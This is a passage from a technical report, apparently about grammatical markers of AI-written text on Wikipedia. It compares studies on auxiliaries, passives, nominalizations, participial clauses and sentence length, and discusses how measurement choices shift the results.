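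Other papers give little help in choosing between them. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* calls the results on parts of speech "quite varied", and one study it covers found no evidence of a difference in part-of-speech patterns. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), a paper on search engines, lists frequent auxiliaries as a known trait of model text without mentioning that the direction varies.

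### Testing the explanations

The studies differ in tagging rules, age of model, tuning, genre and prompt, and any of these might account for the conflict.

Tagging rules don't explain why the models used more auxiliaries than humans in the news study, because the difference remains when copulas are excluded. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues also ran a parser, which separates copulas from other auxiliaries. Copulas made up 1.26% of the human text and 1.86% to 2.28% of the models' text. Ordinary helping verbs made up 1.91% of the human text and 2.55% to 2.74% of the models'. Subtracting the copulas from the auxiliary totals, as the earlier Universal Dependencies rules would, leaves roughly 2.6% for humans and 3.6% to 3.8% for the models.

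**Age and size of the model.** Age does not explain the difference well either. GPT-3.5 reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, before any of the six base models, and it cut "is" and "are". Size has a small effect. The largest LLaMa model, at 5.41%, was closer to the human rate than the smallest, at 5.65%, but it was nine times as large and closed only about 13% of the gap.

Every model that used fewer auxiliaries than human writers was instruction-tuned, and every model that used more was not. Four studies that differ in so many other ways are too few to prove the connection, but it agrees with what Reinhart and colleagues found for grammar in general. The connection also makes the news result less relevant to Wikipedia, where an editor who uses a model is almost certainly using a tuned chatbot. Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because the six base models in the news study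 used about 50% more auxiliaries than the journalists. If only tuning mattered, they should have roughly matched the journalists, as Reinhart and colleagues' base models matched human writers on most features.

The human-written text in the news comparison is unusually compressed. A lead paragraph packs names, places and events into one or two long sentences, and its auxiliary rate of 3.81% is well below the 6% of the web collection. The models' rates, 5.41% to 6.02%, are close to the web figure. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that language models blur the differences between genres, an effect they call register levelling. If so, the models wrote something like average English, and they might differ little from human authors in a genre with more auxiliaries.

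**Prompt.** The models in the news study had only the facts in the headline, while the journalists had the whole story. The human paragraphs contain about 25,000 sentences and each model's versions contain between 27,000 and 37,000, so more of the model text comes from the second and third sentences of a story, which tend to be less compressed than the first. Georgiou's prompt, by contrast, asked for a "formal academic register", which might by itself produce more nouns and fewer auxiliaries. The teachers were writing sample answers for learners.

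The instruction may matter even when a tuned model is revising human text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* prints three passages from student essays on self-driving cars beside a model's revision of each. A hand count under the current Universal Dependencies rules gives these results:

| Instruction | Model | Student's passage | Model's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General revision | GPT-5 mini | 6 of 140 words (4.3%) | 2 of 90 words (2.2%) |
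| Expand the ideas | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 70 words (12.9%) | 3 of 56 words (5.4%) |
| Correct the grammar | Claude Haiku | 3 of 32 words (9.4%) | 5 of 47 words (10.6%) |

The researchers picked these passages to illustrate heavy rewriting. Each row has a different model and a different instruction, so the table cannot separate their effects. In the Gemini example, "we are always looking for the 'next thing'" became "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement drives innovation", which replaces an auxiliary and a verb with a string of nouns. Claude kept the student's "would", "do" and "is", and added "are" in a new clause about production costs and "can" in another about using the cars efficiently. If that pattern held across many essays, counting auxiliaries would miss articles whose editors had asked a chatbot only to correct their grammar.

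A cleaner test would take Wikipedia passages written before ChatGPT and, as in Reinhart and colleagues' design, have the base and tuned versions of one model continue them. A single tagger would count copulas and auxiliary verbs separately. The tuned version could then revise the passages under several instructions, which would show how much of the fall in auxiliaries comes from tuning and how much from the instructions.

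## Counting passive sentences

Model text contains fewer auxiliary verbs than human text, and this may be partly because it contains fewer passives. Programs can find most passives but classify borderline cases differently, and researchers divide the count by different totals. Published claims about passives in model text also conflict, partly because some misreport the studies they cite.

### How software finds a passive

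The simplest method is to run a part-of-speech tagger and search for a form of "be" or "get" followed by a past participle, such as "built" or "repaired". The search has to allow for words in between, as in "was later rebuilt". It also depends on accurate tagging, because "built" is a participle in "was built" but a past tense verb in "they built".

A parser gives more direct evidence because it has labels for passives. In "She has been killed", the parser in spaCy, a free language-analysis library, labels "she" as a passive subject. *PassivePy*, by Sepehri, Mirshafiee and Markowitz, presents a passive detector built on spaCy. It separates full passives, such as "this was broken by him", from truncated (agentless) ones. A plain search for "by" would confuse the two, since "The bridge was completed by 1890" contains "by" but does not name a builder.

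These invented examples show where a search for "be" or "get" plus a participle goes wrong:

| Wording | Passives the search finds | Actual passives |
|---|---|---|
| "The engineer was interested in arches" | 1, if the tagger takes "interested" for a participle | 0, because "interested" is an adjective |
| "The bridge is located near the mill" | 1 | Debatable, because it describes a state, not an action |
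| "The bridge built in 1890 collapsed" | 0 | 1, with "that was" left out |
| "It was built in 1890 and widened in 1934" | 1 | 2, sharing one "was" |

The second case matters for encyclopedias because many articles about places use "is located in" in their first sentence. The third is a reduced passive, which Biber's scheme counts separately. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) lists the scheme's features with examples from student reports. It has separate entries for agentless passives and passives with "by", but classes "total damages requested by plaintiffs" as a participle phrase after a noun. So if a model shortens "the bridge, which was built in 1890" to "the bridge built in 1890", the agentless passive rate falls, even though the phrase is still passive in meaning and still omits the builder.

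Sepehri and colleagues report accuracies of 97% and 98% on two test collections. These figures are good, but when most sentences are active, a program can have high accuracy and still miss many passives. If 12 of 100 sentences are passive, a program that labels every sentence active is 88% accurate. A program with 97% accuracy makes three mistakes, and if all three are missed passives, it misses a quarter of the passives.

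Counting errors can also change the measured gap between human and model text. Suppose a human text has 10 true passives and a model text has 5, and the program wrongly counts 2 more in each, such as "was interested". The counts become 12 and 7, so a 50% drop looks like 42%. Missing one passive in ten on both sides leaves the ratio unchanged. The worst errors fall mostly on one side, as they would if the program miscounted reduced passives and models used many more of them than people do. Checking a few hundred sentences from each side by hand would reveal such errors.

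### Choosing a denominator

Researchers can divide the number of passives by words, sentences or clauses, and the results can point in opposite directions if a model writes longer sentences. These figures are invented:

| | Human article | Model article | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Sentences | 50 | 40 | |
| Clauses with a full verb | 90 | 70 | |
| Passives | 10 | 9 | |
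| Passives per 1,000 words | 10 | 9 | −10% |
| Passives per 100 sentences | 20 | 22.5 | +13% |
| Passives per 100 clauses | 11.1 | 12.9 | +16% |

The model's article has one fewer passive, but it also has fewer sentences and clauses for the same number of words. The rate per clause comes closest to measuring a writer's preference, because the writer can choose between active and passive in most clauses. It is still imperfect, since some clauses, such as "the bridge stands", have no passive version. The rate also depends on what counts as a clause. If the human article has 5 participial clauses and the model article has 20, including them gives 10.5 passives per 100 clauses for the human and 10.0 for the model, which reverses the result.

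A fourth measure is the share of sentences that contain at least one passive, which Sepehri and colleagues' program also reports. The human passage about Hollin Bridge at the start of this report has three passives in four sentences, or 75 per 100 sentences. Two of the three are in the same sentence, so 50% of its sentences contain a passive. A writer can lower this share without removing any passives by joining short sentences that contain them.

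The number of passives per 1,000 words is the easiest rate to compare across studies, because Biber's method uses it. Publishing the raw counts of words, sentences, clauses and passives lets readers calculate other rates.

### Fewer passives in chatbot text

Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used agentless passives at roughly half the human rate when it continued human texts. The base versions of Llama 3 were closer to the human rate, which again suggests that instruction tuning causes the difference.

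Colando and colleagues also found that experts used more agentless passives than newer models did. They compared 278 articles from statistics journals and a statistics magazine, all published before ChatGPT, with academic text by GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The texts were less closely matched than those Reinhart and colleagues compared, because the models continued papers from many fields while the experts all wrote about applied statistics.

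In 1,619 reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, the rate of agentless passives fell by 0.23 standard deviations between 2021–2022 and 2024–2025. This was a smaller change than the rise in present participles (0.93) or nominalizations (0.41). Some of the students probably used a chatbot and others did not, which would make every shift smaller than the effect of a chatbot on one report.

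The evidence from Wikipedia itself comes from Huang and colleagues. Revision lowered the passive rate in their experiment, although the rate on real Wikipedia pages has risen. They show the size of the drop only in a chart and give no formula for the rate, but they group it with sentence-level measures, so it is probably a rate per sentence. If so, the drop per word was larger than the chart suggests, because revision also made sentences longer. For example, if passives fell from 30 to 27 per 100 sentences while the average sentence grew from 20 words to 24, the rate per sentence would fall by 10%, but the rate per 1,000 words would fall by 25%, from 15 to 11.3.

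Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdańsk who studies chatbots, told the Reuters Institute that ChatGPT and the writing tool Grammarly also avoid the passive when they review drafts. Writing guides have long recommended the active voice, and the models may have learned this preference from them or from the people who rated their answers, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

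### Where the opposite claim comes from

Two papers state that model text contains more passives. Each cites a single study for it, and neither study reports that result.

| Paper making the claim | Study it cites | What the cited study reports |
|---|---|---|
| *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* | Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues | More auxiliaries and copulas in six base models; no passive rate |
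| Colando and colleagues, in their review of earlier research | Reinhart and colleagues | About half the human rate of agentless passives in GPT-4o |

The first claim may still be partly right. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues give the share of words that are auxiliaries of any kind, and separate shares for copulas and ordinary helping verbs. Their list of grammatical functions leaves out any that make up less than 1% of the human text, which probably includes the helping verb of the passive. Subtraction gives a rough estimate of what is missing:

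human text: 3.81% − 1.26% − 1.91% = 0.64%

The same subtraction leaves between 1.00% and 1.07% for the six models. Most of this remainder is probably the "was" or "been" of a passive, so the models may have used roughly 55% to 65% more passives per word than the journalists. The journalists wrote longer sentences, so the gap per sentence would be smaller.

This estimate applies only to base models, so it doesn't contradict the results for chatbots. But it fits poorly with the finding that the base versions of Llama 3 stayed close to human writers. The compressed style of news openings may explain the difference, as it may for auxiliaries.

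The second claim looks like a slip. Alex Reinhart is an author of both papers, and in Colando and colleagues' own data, model text has fewer passives than expert writing. The earlier paper's discussion lists the passive, participial clauses and nominalizations as features that separate models from people, without specifying which group uses each one more. A reader could easily assume that models use more of all three.

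Papers can also cite a correct result too broadly. Huang and colleagues write that "LLMs" use the passive at about half the human rate, but Reinhart and colleagues reported that figure only for GPT-4o and only for agentless passives.

### How passives and auxiliaries overlap

Suppose a human-written article of 1,000 words has 90 auxiliaries, 16 of them in passives. A model rewrites it and removes half of the passives, for example by changing "The bridge was built in 1890" to "The bridge opened in 1890". The other auxiliaries and the article's length stay the same.

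| Auxiliaries per 1,000 words | Human article | Model article |
|---|---|---|
| In passives | 16 | 8 |
| All others | 74 | 74 |
| Total | 90 | 82 |

A single change in the model's writing lowers the auxiliary rate from 9.0% to 8.2%. In the earlier example, where human articles averaged 9% and model articles 7.5%, that drop would account for more than half of the gap.

The overlap is smaller in text with fewer passives. In the Universal Dependencies web collection, about 12% of auxiliaries are neither copulas nor ordinary helpers, and most of those are part of passives. Halving the passives there would lower the auxiliary count by about 6%, compared with 9% in the invented article.

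Treating a low passive rate and a low auxiliary rate as independent markers leads to overconfidence. Suppose each is twice as common in model articles as in human ones. If they were independent, finding both would multiply the odds that a model wrote the article by four. If the auxiliary rate is low only because the passives are missing, finding both only doubles the odds.

Counting passive auxiliaries, copulas and other helping verbs separately solves this problem. In the example, the number of other helping verbs is the same on both sides, which correctly shows that the model avoids only passives.

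### Whether encyclopedias make the gap easier to see

In principle, the difference between human and AI text should be clearer in genres that use many passives. If a model halves the passive rate in every genre, the gap in passive counts grows in proportion to the human rate, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that rate. The table assumes 500-word passages in which passives occur independently of one another.

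| | Genre with few passives | Genre with many passives |
|---|---|---|
| Human passives per 1,000 words | 4 | 16 |
| Expected per passage, human and model | 2 and 1 | 8 and 4 |
| Standard deviation of the human count | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.7 | 1.4 |

With four times as many passives, the gap is twice as large relative to chance variation, so a researcher needs only about a quarter as many passages to detect it. The advantage would be smaller in real encyclopedia articles, because passives cluster. A history section may have one in every other sentence and a description of the landscape may have none, so the counts vary more than the calculation assumes.

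No study here confirms that the gap is larger in encyclopedias, because Huang and colleagues measured passives only on Wikipedia and Reinhart and colleagues only in other genres. Models may also preserve more passives in encyclopedic writing than elsewhere, since they learned the genre partly from Wikipedia. Researchers could test this by having the same models revise pre-ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia, news and fiction, then comparing the drop in passives per clause.

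## Counting nouns, nominalizations and "-ing" phrases

In the chatbot's version of the Hollin Bridge article, nominalizations and participial clauses replaced passives and their auxiliaries. Nouns, nominalizations and participial clauses can therefore become more common as auxiliaries and passives become rarer.

### Nouns and pronouns

The noun rate is the number of words that a tagger labels as nouns, divided by the total number of words. Taggers usually have separate labels for common nouns such as "bridge" and proper nouns such as "England", so a researcher has to decide whether to count both. The rate also depends on how the program counts names of several words. In "Hollin Bridge spans the River Wenn near Long Marden", six of the nine words belong to names, so the noun rate is 67%. If the program first joins each name into one item, three of the six items are nouns, and the rate is 50%.

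The choice matters for encyclopedias because they contain so many names. *A practical approach to language complexity* (2012), which compares the English and Simple English Wikipedias, found that names of people, places and organisations are especially common in the genre. It counts parts of speech both with and without joining the words of a name into one noun. Reporting common and proper nouns separately keeps names out of the common noun count.

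Pronouns are easier to count, but studies differ on whether to count possessives as pronouns. Reinhart groups "its" with "it", so "Its completion in 1890" contains a pronoun under that scheme.

### Finding nominalizations by their endings

Taggers have no standard label for nominalizations, so programs search for typical endings. pybiber, a free program that counts Biber's features, looks for common nouns ending in "-tion", "-ment", "-ness" or "-ity", and their plurals. *NOMZ Nominalizations*, an entry in an online catalogue of grammatical features, gives the full rule, including 57 words that the program ignores because their endings are coincidental, such as "city", "moment" and "station".

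In the chatbot's Hollin Bridge passage, this rule counts six nominalizations, the same as the hand count at the start of this report, but only because two errors cancel out. It correctly counts "completion", "transportation", "movement", "restoration" and "vulnerability". It misses "widening" and wrongly counts "communities", which names groups of people, not an action or a quality.

The rule misses nouns with other endings, such as "expansion", "closure" and "removal", and nouns that look the same as the verb, such as "repair" and "collapse". It also misses "solution", which comes from "solve", because it is on the list of exceptions. In articles about places, false hits are probably the bigger problem, since "population", "municipality", "parliament" and "monument" all fit the pattern.

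As with passives, false matches that are equally common in human and model text make the gap between the two look smaller than it is. Reading the 50 most frequent matches in each, and removing the false ones from both, would fix most of this.

### Finding participial clauses with a parser

A tagger's label for "-ing" verbs is too broad to use alone. According to *VBG Non-finite -ing forms (all)*, from the same catalogue, it covers participial clauses, progressive verbs, "going to" and shortened relative clauses ("the road linking the towns"). Gerunds, which take the place of a noun phrase, also cause errors because they look just like participles, as *English ing clauses and their problems* explains.

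A parser can separate most of these constructions. In *VBG_CLAUSE Present participial clauses*, the basic pattern is an "-ing" verb that the parser attaches to another verb as an adverbial clause. pybiber also accepts some clauses that the parser labels as complements, and it requires a punctuation mark immediately before the participle. These invented examples show the effect:

| Wording | Participial clause? | pybiber's pattern |
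|---|---|---|
| "The road runs north, linking two towns" | Yes | Finds it |
| "The road runs north linking two towns" | Yes | Misses it, because there is no comma |
| "The road runs north, thereby linking two towns" | Yes | Misses it, because "thereby" follows the comma |
| "The road linking the towns runs north" | No, a shortened relative clause | Ignores it |
| "Linking the towns took years" | No, a gerund | Ignores it if the parser labels it as the subject |

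The comma requirement prevents many false hits but makes the count depend on punctuation habits. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) quotes a study by *The Economist* in which recent models used fewer commas than human writers. If these models also leave out commas before participles, pybiber will undercount participial clauses in their text. Running both patterns on the same texts would show how much the comma requirement changes the count.

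### How far chatbots differ from people

Reinhart and colleagues used pseudobibeR, a related program that looks for the same four noun endings. The table gives the human rate per 1,000 words and each model's rate as a percentage of it. The two Llama figures in each cell are for the smaller and the larger model.

| Feature | Human rate | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini | Llama 3, instruction-tuned | Llama 3, base |
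|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 527% | 481% | 224%, 261% | 94%, 102% |
| Shortened relative clauses with "-ing" | 1.3 | 243% | 293% | 125%, 124% | 101%, 113% |
| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 214% | 209% | 145%, 151% | 88%, 91% |
| Gerunds | 3.0 | 152% | 156% | 119%, 124% | 83%, 86% |
| All other nouns | 240.6 | 103% | 97% | 91%, 95% | 91%, 94% |

GPT-4o used participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations at 2.1 times. At these rates, a 500-word passage by GPT-4o has four or five participial clauses and about 16 nominalizations, compared with about one and about seven in a passage by a human writer. The base models again stayed near the human rates.

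A ratio does not show how consistent a difference is from text to text. For that, Reinhart and colleagues give an effect size called paired Cohen's d. For each of the 8,290 texts, the researcher subtracts the rate in the human passage from the rate in the model's passage, and then calculates:

d = average of the differences / standard deviation of the differences

For GPT-4o, d is 1.38 for participial clauses and 1.23 for nominalizations. The average difference in participial clauses is about 7.3 per 1,000 words, which implies that those differences have a standard deviation of about 5.3 per 1,000 words. If the differences were normally distributed, GPT-4o's passage would have the higher rate in about 92% of pairs for participial clauses and 89% for nominalizations. These percentages are rough because many human passages contain no participial clauses.

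The ratio and d can rank features differently. GPT-4o used "that" relative clauses, such as "the dog that bit me", 2.6 times as often as people did. This ratio was higher than the one for nominalizations, but d was only 0.77, so the difference was much less consistent.

The total number of nouns differed little between the human and AI passages. Including nominalizations and gerunds, the human passages had about 258 nouns per 1,000 words, compared with 284 for GPT-4o and 254 for the larger tuned Llama model. Nominalizations account for about two-thirds of GPT-4o's 10% increase over the human total. Llama's total is slightly lower than the human one, even though it used 51% more nominalizations. Researchers who call chatbot prose noun-heavy are therefore describing the kind of noun more than the number.

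### Why nouns change so little on Wikipedia

In the revision experiment by Huang and colleagues, nouns rose slightly, pronouns fell, and prepositions and conjunctions remained stable. The proportion of prepositions on real pages has risen steadily, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to models. The researchers' summary table also marks nouns as rising on real pages, while their detailed discussion calls them stable.

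One reason for the small effect is that encyclopedias already use few personal pronouns, especially "I", "we" and "you". In Reinhart and colleagues' data, GPT-4o used about a quarter fewer personal pronouns than people did, and "I", "we" and "you" made up about 85% of the drop. The larger tuned Llama model used about as many pronouns as people, so not every model shows the drop.

A second reason why nouns rose by 14% in the model-written essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* but only slightly on Wikipedia may be that encyclopedia articles start with fewer pronouns to replace and more nouns. Suppose an essay has 100 pronouns and 200 nouns per 1,000 words, and an encyclopedia article has 30 pronouns and 330 nouns. If a model replaces half of the pronouns in each with nouns, the essay gains 50 nouns, a rise of 25%, while the article gains 15, a rise of less than 5%.

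Names limit the change further, since a model that revises an article about the River Wenn has to keep the river's name. The genre also seems to determine the mix of word types. *A practical approach to language complexity* compared collections of text by the angle between their part-of-speech profiles, where 0 degrees means an identical mix. Simple English Wikipedia was only about 8 degrees from the main English edition, although its editors use basic vocabulary. The main edition was 26 degrees from the Brown Corpus, a general collection of American English, and 48 degrees from a collection of telephone conversations.

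### How well other studies agree

In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed 44 studies, 40 of which examined grammar. They conclude that model text contains more nouns, determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and prepositions than human text. But only a few studies support each claim:

| Claim about model text | Studies in favour | Evidence against |
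|---|---|---|
| More nouns, determiners and prepositions | Three, including one on tweets and one on answers to questions | One study found no difference in part-of-speech patterns; news text had fewer nouns |
| More nominalizations | Two, one on essays and one by Reinhart and colleagues | None in the survey |
| Fewer proper nouns | Three | None in the survey |
| Fewer first-person pronouns | One | News text had more pronouns overall |

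The finding on proper nouns may matter most for encyclopedias. If a model uses more common nouns and fewer proper nouns, the two changes partly cancel in a combined noun rate.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of texts. Scientific writing appears in 14 of the 44 studies, and news and essays in 10 each. Wikipedia articles are among the less common genres. One study found that model-written Wikipedia entries differed substantially from human ones, and that the models differed greatly from one another, but it did not describe the differences in detail. Forty studies examined English text, and 25 used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

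The evidence on adjectives is a good reason to treat the survey's summary with care. Terčon and Dobrovoljc conclude that models use fewer adjectives than humans, but GPT-4o used adjectives before nouns at 150% of the human rate. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also lists adjectives before nouns, along with nouns and nominalizations, as typical of ChatGPT's style.

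Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found the opposite pattern in news, where six base models used fewer nouns and more pronouns than *New York Times* journalists. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same articles with a detailed computer grammar of English. In samples of 25,000 sentences, the journalists used 1,736 participial clauses and the models used 1,116 on average. Reinhart and colleagues found the reverse for chatbots.

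Part of this gap comes from sentence length, because the journalists wrote longer sentences and the samples contain equal numbers of sentences. The computer grammar also defines participial clauses in its own way. The type of model probably matters more, since base versions of Llama 3 used participial clauses about as often as people did. The news result is therefore little reason to doubt that the marker works for chatbots. Zamaraeva and colleagues also found that noun compounds, such as "stone bridge", varied more between newspapers and Wikipedia than between journalists and models, so a noun rate from one genre is a poor baseline for another.

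### Trailing "-ing" phrases on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors noticed participial clauses without using a parser. Their guide to signs of AI writing notes, under the heading "Superficial analyses", that chatbots often comment on a fact's significance by attaching an "-ing" phrase to the end of a sentence. The editors object mainly to the content of these comments, which are usually unattributed opinions or conclusions that no cited source states. Newer chatbots that can search the web may attribute the comments to a named source, whether or not that source says anything similar.

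One example comes from an article on Douera, a town in Algeria. The sentence opens with "As of the April 2008 census", goes on to state that "the population of Douera stood at approximately 56,998 inhabitants" and ends with "creating a lively community within its borders". A plain rewrite would be:

> Douera had 56,998 inhabitants at the April 2008 census.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 22 | 9 |
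| Participial clauses | 1 | 0 |
| Nominalizations found by the suffix rule | 2 | 0 |
| Nouns | 7 | 4 |
| Noun rate | 32% | 44% |

Only the participial clause works as a marker here. The noun rate rises when it should fall, because the rewrite keeps the names and drops the words around them. The number of nominalizations falls, but both matches ("population" and "community") are false positives.

The next two sentences of the Douera article also end with "-ing" phrases, one starting "further enhancing" and the other "offering". The pybiber pattern should find "creating" and "offering" but miss "enhancing", because "further" separates it from the comma.

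Many trailing phrases are harmless. "The road runs north, linking two towns", for example, states a fact that a reader can check on a map. The guide lists words to watch for, including "highlighting", "underscoring", "reflecting" and "contributing to", and a researcher could count these separately from other participles. But "creating" is not on the list, so a count of the listed words would miss the Douera example. The guide also gives no rates, and editors chose its examples because they looked suspicious, so it cannot show how often human editors write such phrases.

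### Which marker separates best

For chatbots in general, participial clauses are the best marker of the three. They have the highest ratio and d, and they ranked first among the 66 features in the random forest that Reinhart and colleagues trained. Nominalizations ranked fifth and other nouns eighth. The forest had to distinguish the models from one another as well as from people, so its ranking is only a rough guide to how well a feature separates human from model text. The total noun rate is the weakest marker, because some models use more nouns than people do and others use fewer.

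The ranking is less certain for encyclopedias. Huang and colleagues found only a slight rise in nouns on Wikipedia, so the noun rate very likely ranks last. They did not count nominalizations or participial clauses, so the evidence for ranking those two higher comes from other genres.

Colando and colleagues found that, in formal writing, models used more nominalizations and participial clauses than students did before ChatGPT, and more than published experts. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found more adverbial clauses in model paraphrases of scientific text than in the originals. Adverbial clauses include participial clauses, but also clauses with "after" or "because". Both results suggest that models would also use more participial clauses than humans in encyclopedia articles. The difference in nominalizations may be smaller there than in Reinhart and colleagues' comparison,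 because formal prose already contains many nominalizations, while their human average includes podcasts and film scripts.

Recent models may also have changed. *The Economist*'s study, as Gruber quotes it, found more Latinate suffixes in their writing than in human texts, which fits a continued preference for nominalizations. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that the newest models overuse nouns as verbs, such as "footnote", which a search for noun endings cannot detect.

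Participial clauses are a less reliable marker in short articles because they are rare. At GPT-4o's rate, a 200-word article would contain fewer than two on average, and about one in six such articles would contain none. A GPT-4o article of that length would have about six nominalizations, compared with about three at the human rate, so for very short articles, using both markers works better than using either alone.

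## Measuring sentence length, depth and openings

The markers discussed so far count particular words and constructions. Sentence length, clause rate, parse-tree depth and sentence openings describe whole sentences, so they also depend on software that finds where each sentence starts and ends.

Sentence length is the number of words divided by the number of sentences. Many studies count tokens (words plus punctuation marks) instead. Clause rate is the number of subordinate clauses divided by the number of sentences. For openings, a program counts the sentences that begin with a pronoun such as "it" and those that begin with an article ("the", "a" or "an"), then divides each count by the total number of sentences. The table applies these definitions to the two invented passages about Hollin Bridge.

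| | Human passage | Chatbot passage |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Subordinate clauses per 100 sentences, with "-ing" clauses | 25 | 100 |
| Subordinate clauses per 100 sentences, without "-ing" clauses | 25 | 0 |
| Sentences that open with a pronoun | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 if "its" counts, otherwise none |
| Sentences that open with an article | 1 of 4 | None |

The chatbot uses subordinate clauses at four times the human rate if "-ing" clauses are counted, and uses none if they are not. A published clause rate therefore means little unless readers know whether it includes "-ing" clauses.

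### Working out a depth by hand

In a Universal Dependencies tree of the invented sentence "The old bridge, which was repaired in 1968, carries lorries," the main verb "carries" is at the top, and every other word is directly below the word it depends on.

| Links from the top | Words |
|---|---|
| 0 | carries |
| 1 | bridge, lorries |
| 2 | the, old, repaired |
| 3 | which, was, 1968 |
| 4 | in |

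The longest path runs from "carries" to "bridge", "repaired", "1968" and "in", so the depth is four. Some researchers also average the depth of all the words, as *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025) does for a Japanese sentence. In the bridge sentence, the depths of the ten words add up to 21, so the average is 2.1. If a parser grouped the words into phrases instead, "1968" would be about eight steps from the top of the same sentence, so depths from the two kinds of parser are not comparable.

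Tree depth is a poor substitute for clause rate because a deep tree does not have to contain a subordinate clause. "The road passes the gate of the tower of the church" also has a depth of four, and its average depth of 2.3 is slightly higher, but it has only one clause and gets its extra depth from a chain of "of" phrases. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) found a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2. As the model trained repeatedly on its own output, its parse trees became deeper because they were wider and more chained, while clauses within clauses became rarer.

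### Lists and bad sentence splitting

Suppose an article has eight sentences of 20 words each, followed by a list of eight bridges with two-word names. If the software treats every list item as a sentence, the average length falls from 20 words to 11. The average depth also falls, from 4 to 2.5, if each real sentence has a depth of four and each name a depth of one. If the software instead attaches the whole list to the last sentence, the average length rises to 22 words.

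Abbreviations cause similar errors. A program that ends a sentence at every period splits "The chapel of St. Anne dates from c. 1420" into three pieces of four, four and one words. The second piece then counts as a sentence that opens with "Anne".

Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, measured how much such debris matters. They compared millions of Wikipedia articles with versions generated by Meta's Llama 2 and cleaned both sets in two steps. The table shows the average number of words per sentence.

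| Cleaning | Human Wikipedia | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| Drop sentences under 3 or over 500 words | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Also drop sentences without a verb or auxiliary | 24.9 | 23.2 |

Cleaning lengthened the average human sentence by 2.4 words, which is more than the gap between human and model text at any stage. A researcher who cleaned only the model's articles would compare 22.5 words for human text with 23.2 for the model and conclude that the model writes longer sentences. Whenever both sets are cleaned with the same script, the human sentences are longer on average.

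### Length, depth and clauses in revised Wikipedia articles

In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, average sentence length and the share of long sentences both rose significantly after models processed the articles. GPT-4o-mini's revisions made Simple English articles more complex, increasing both depth and clause rate, but hardly changed the complexity of Featured Articles. The researchers' summary table marks both measures as rising without separating the two groups, so someone reading only the table would expect a change in Featured Articles that the detailed results do not support.

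A sentence can get longer without getting deeper. "The bridge opened in 1890" has five words and a depth of two, and "The old stone bridge opened in May 1890" has eight words and the same depth. If the models mostly added modifiers like these to Featured Articles, that would explain why length rose while depth hardly changed. The researchers again give only charts, which are not enough to confirm this.

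Evidence from other kinds of text is just as mixed. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* lists five studies that found a difference in syntactic complexity, four of which found model text more complex. Most studies of this kind measure dependency distance, the number of positions between a word and the word it depends on. But Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found longer distances in human news text than in text from five of their six base models. In sentences of 21 to 30 words, the average was 3.64 for the journalists and 3.51 to 3.53 for those five models. *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in maximum tree depth between researchers' own summaries of their work and model-written ones.

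In news text, models more consistently show higher clause rates than journalists. Subordinate clauses made up 3.64% of phrases in the journalists' parse trees and 3.84% to 4.34% in the models'. In the same news data, Zamaraeva and colleagues found an average of 6,721 relative clauses in 25,000 model sentences, compared with 4,929 in 25,000 human ones. The models' sentences were also shorter, so the gap per word is larger. However, these were base models, and the journalists used more participial clauses, which chatbots favour. A total clause rate would combine these opposing trends.

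### Pronoun and article openings

Huang and colleagues found that revision reduced the share of sentences that open with a pronoun. Their paper is inconsistent about sentences that open with an article ("a", "an" or "the"). The summary table lists these openings as unchanged by the models, while the appendix describes models as avoiding them. Without numbers, readers can't tell which is right, so only the pronoun result is usable for now.

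They illustrate the habit with a sentence that opens with "The team" and describes its members working hard to meet a deadline. The model-style version is "Hard work from the team ensured the project was completed on time". It no longer opens with "The", but it adds a passive and an auxiliary, even though revision lowered the rates of both on average in their experiment.

Longer sentences may partly explain why fewer sentences open with a pronoun. In the human passage about Hollin Bridge, two of the four sentences open with "It". If a model merges those two into one that still opens with "It", the share falls from 50% to 33% without any tendency to avoid the word. To separate the two effects, a researcher can check whether the model merged the pronoun sentences into neighbouring ones or kept them separate and changed their first words.

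Some openings need more than one word to identify. When Ju and colleagues read Llama 2's versions of Wikipedia articles, they found more essay-like closing sentences than in the originals. One of the Llama 2 versions ended with a passage beginning "In conclusion, the letter a is an important and versatile letter". The passage opens with a preposition, so it would not count toward either opening marker.

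Base models also start more clauses with a conjunction than journalists do, as in "But the observation suits him". In the news samples of Zamaraeva and colleagues, such clauses occurred 2,076 times in the model text and 939 times in the journalists' text. Encyclopedia editors probably use these openings less than journalists do.

### Similar averages, different spread

A group of texts can match human writing on average but vary more or less from text to text. *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues, 2025) compares the opening sentences of 2,424 Wikipedia articles with ten-sentence descriptions of the same subjects by six models, which were given only the title. The table shows the average number of tokens per sentence and its standard deviation across texts.

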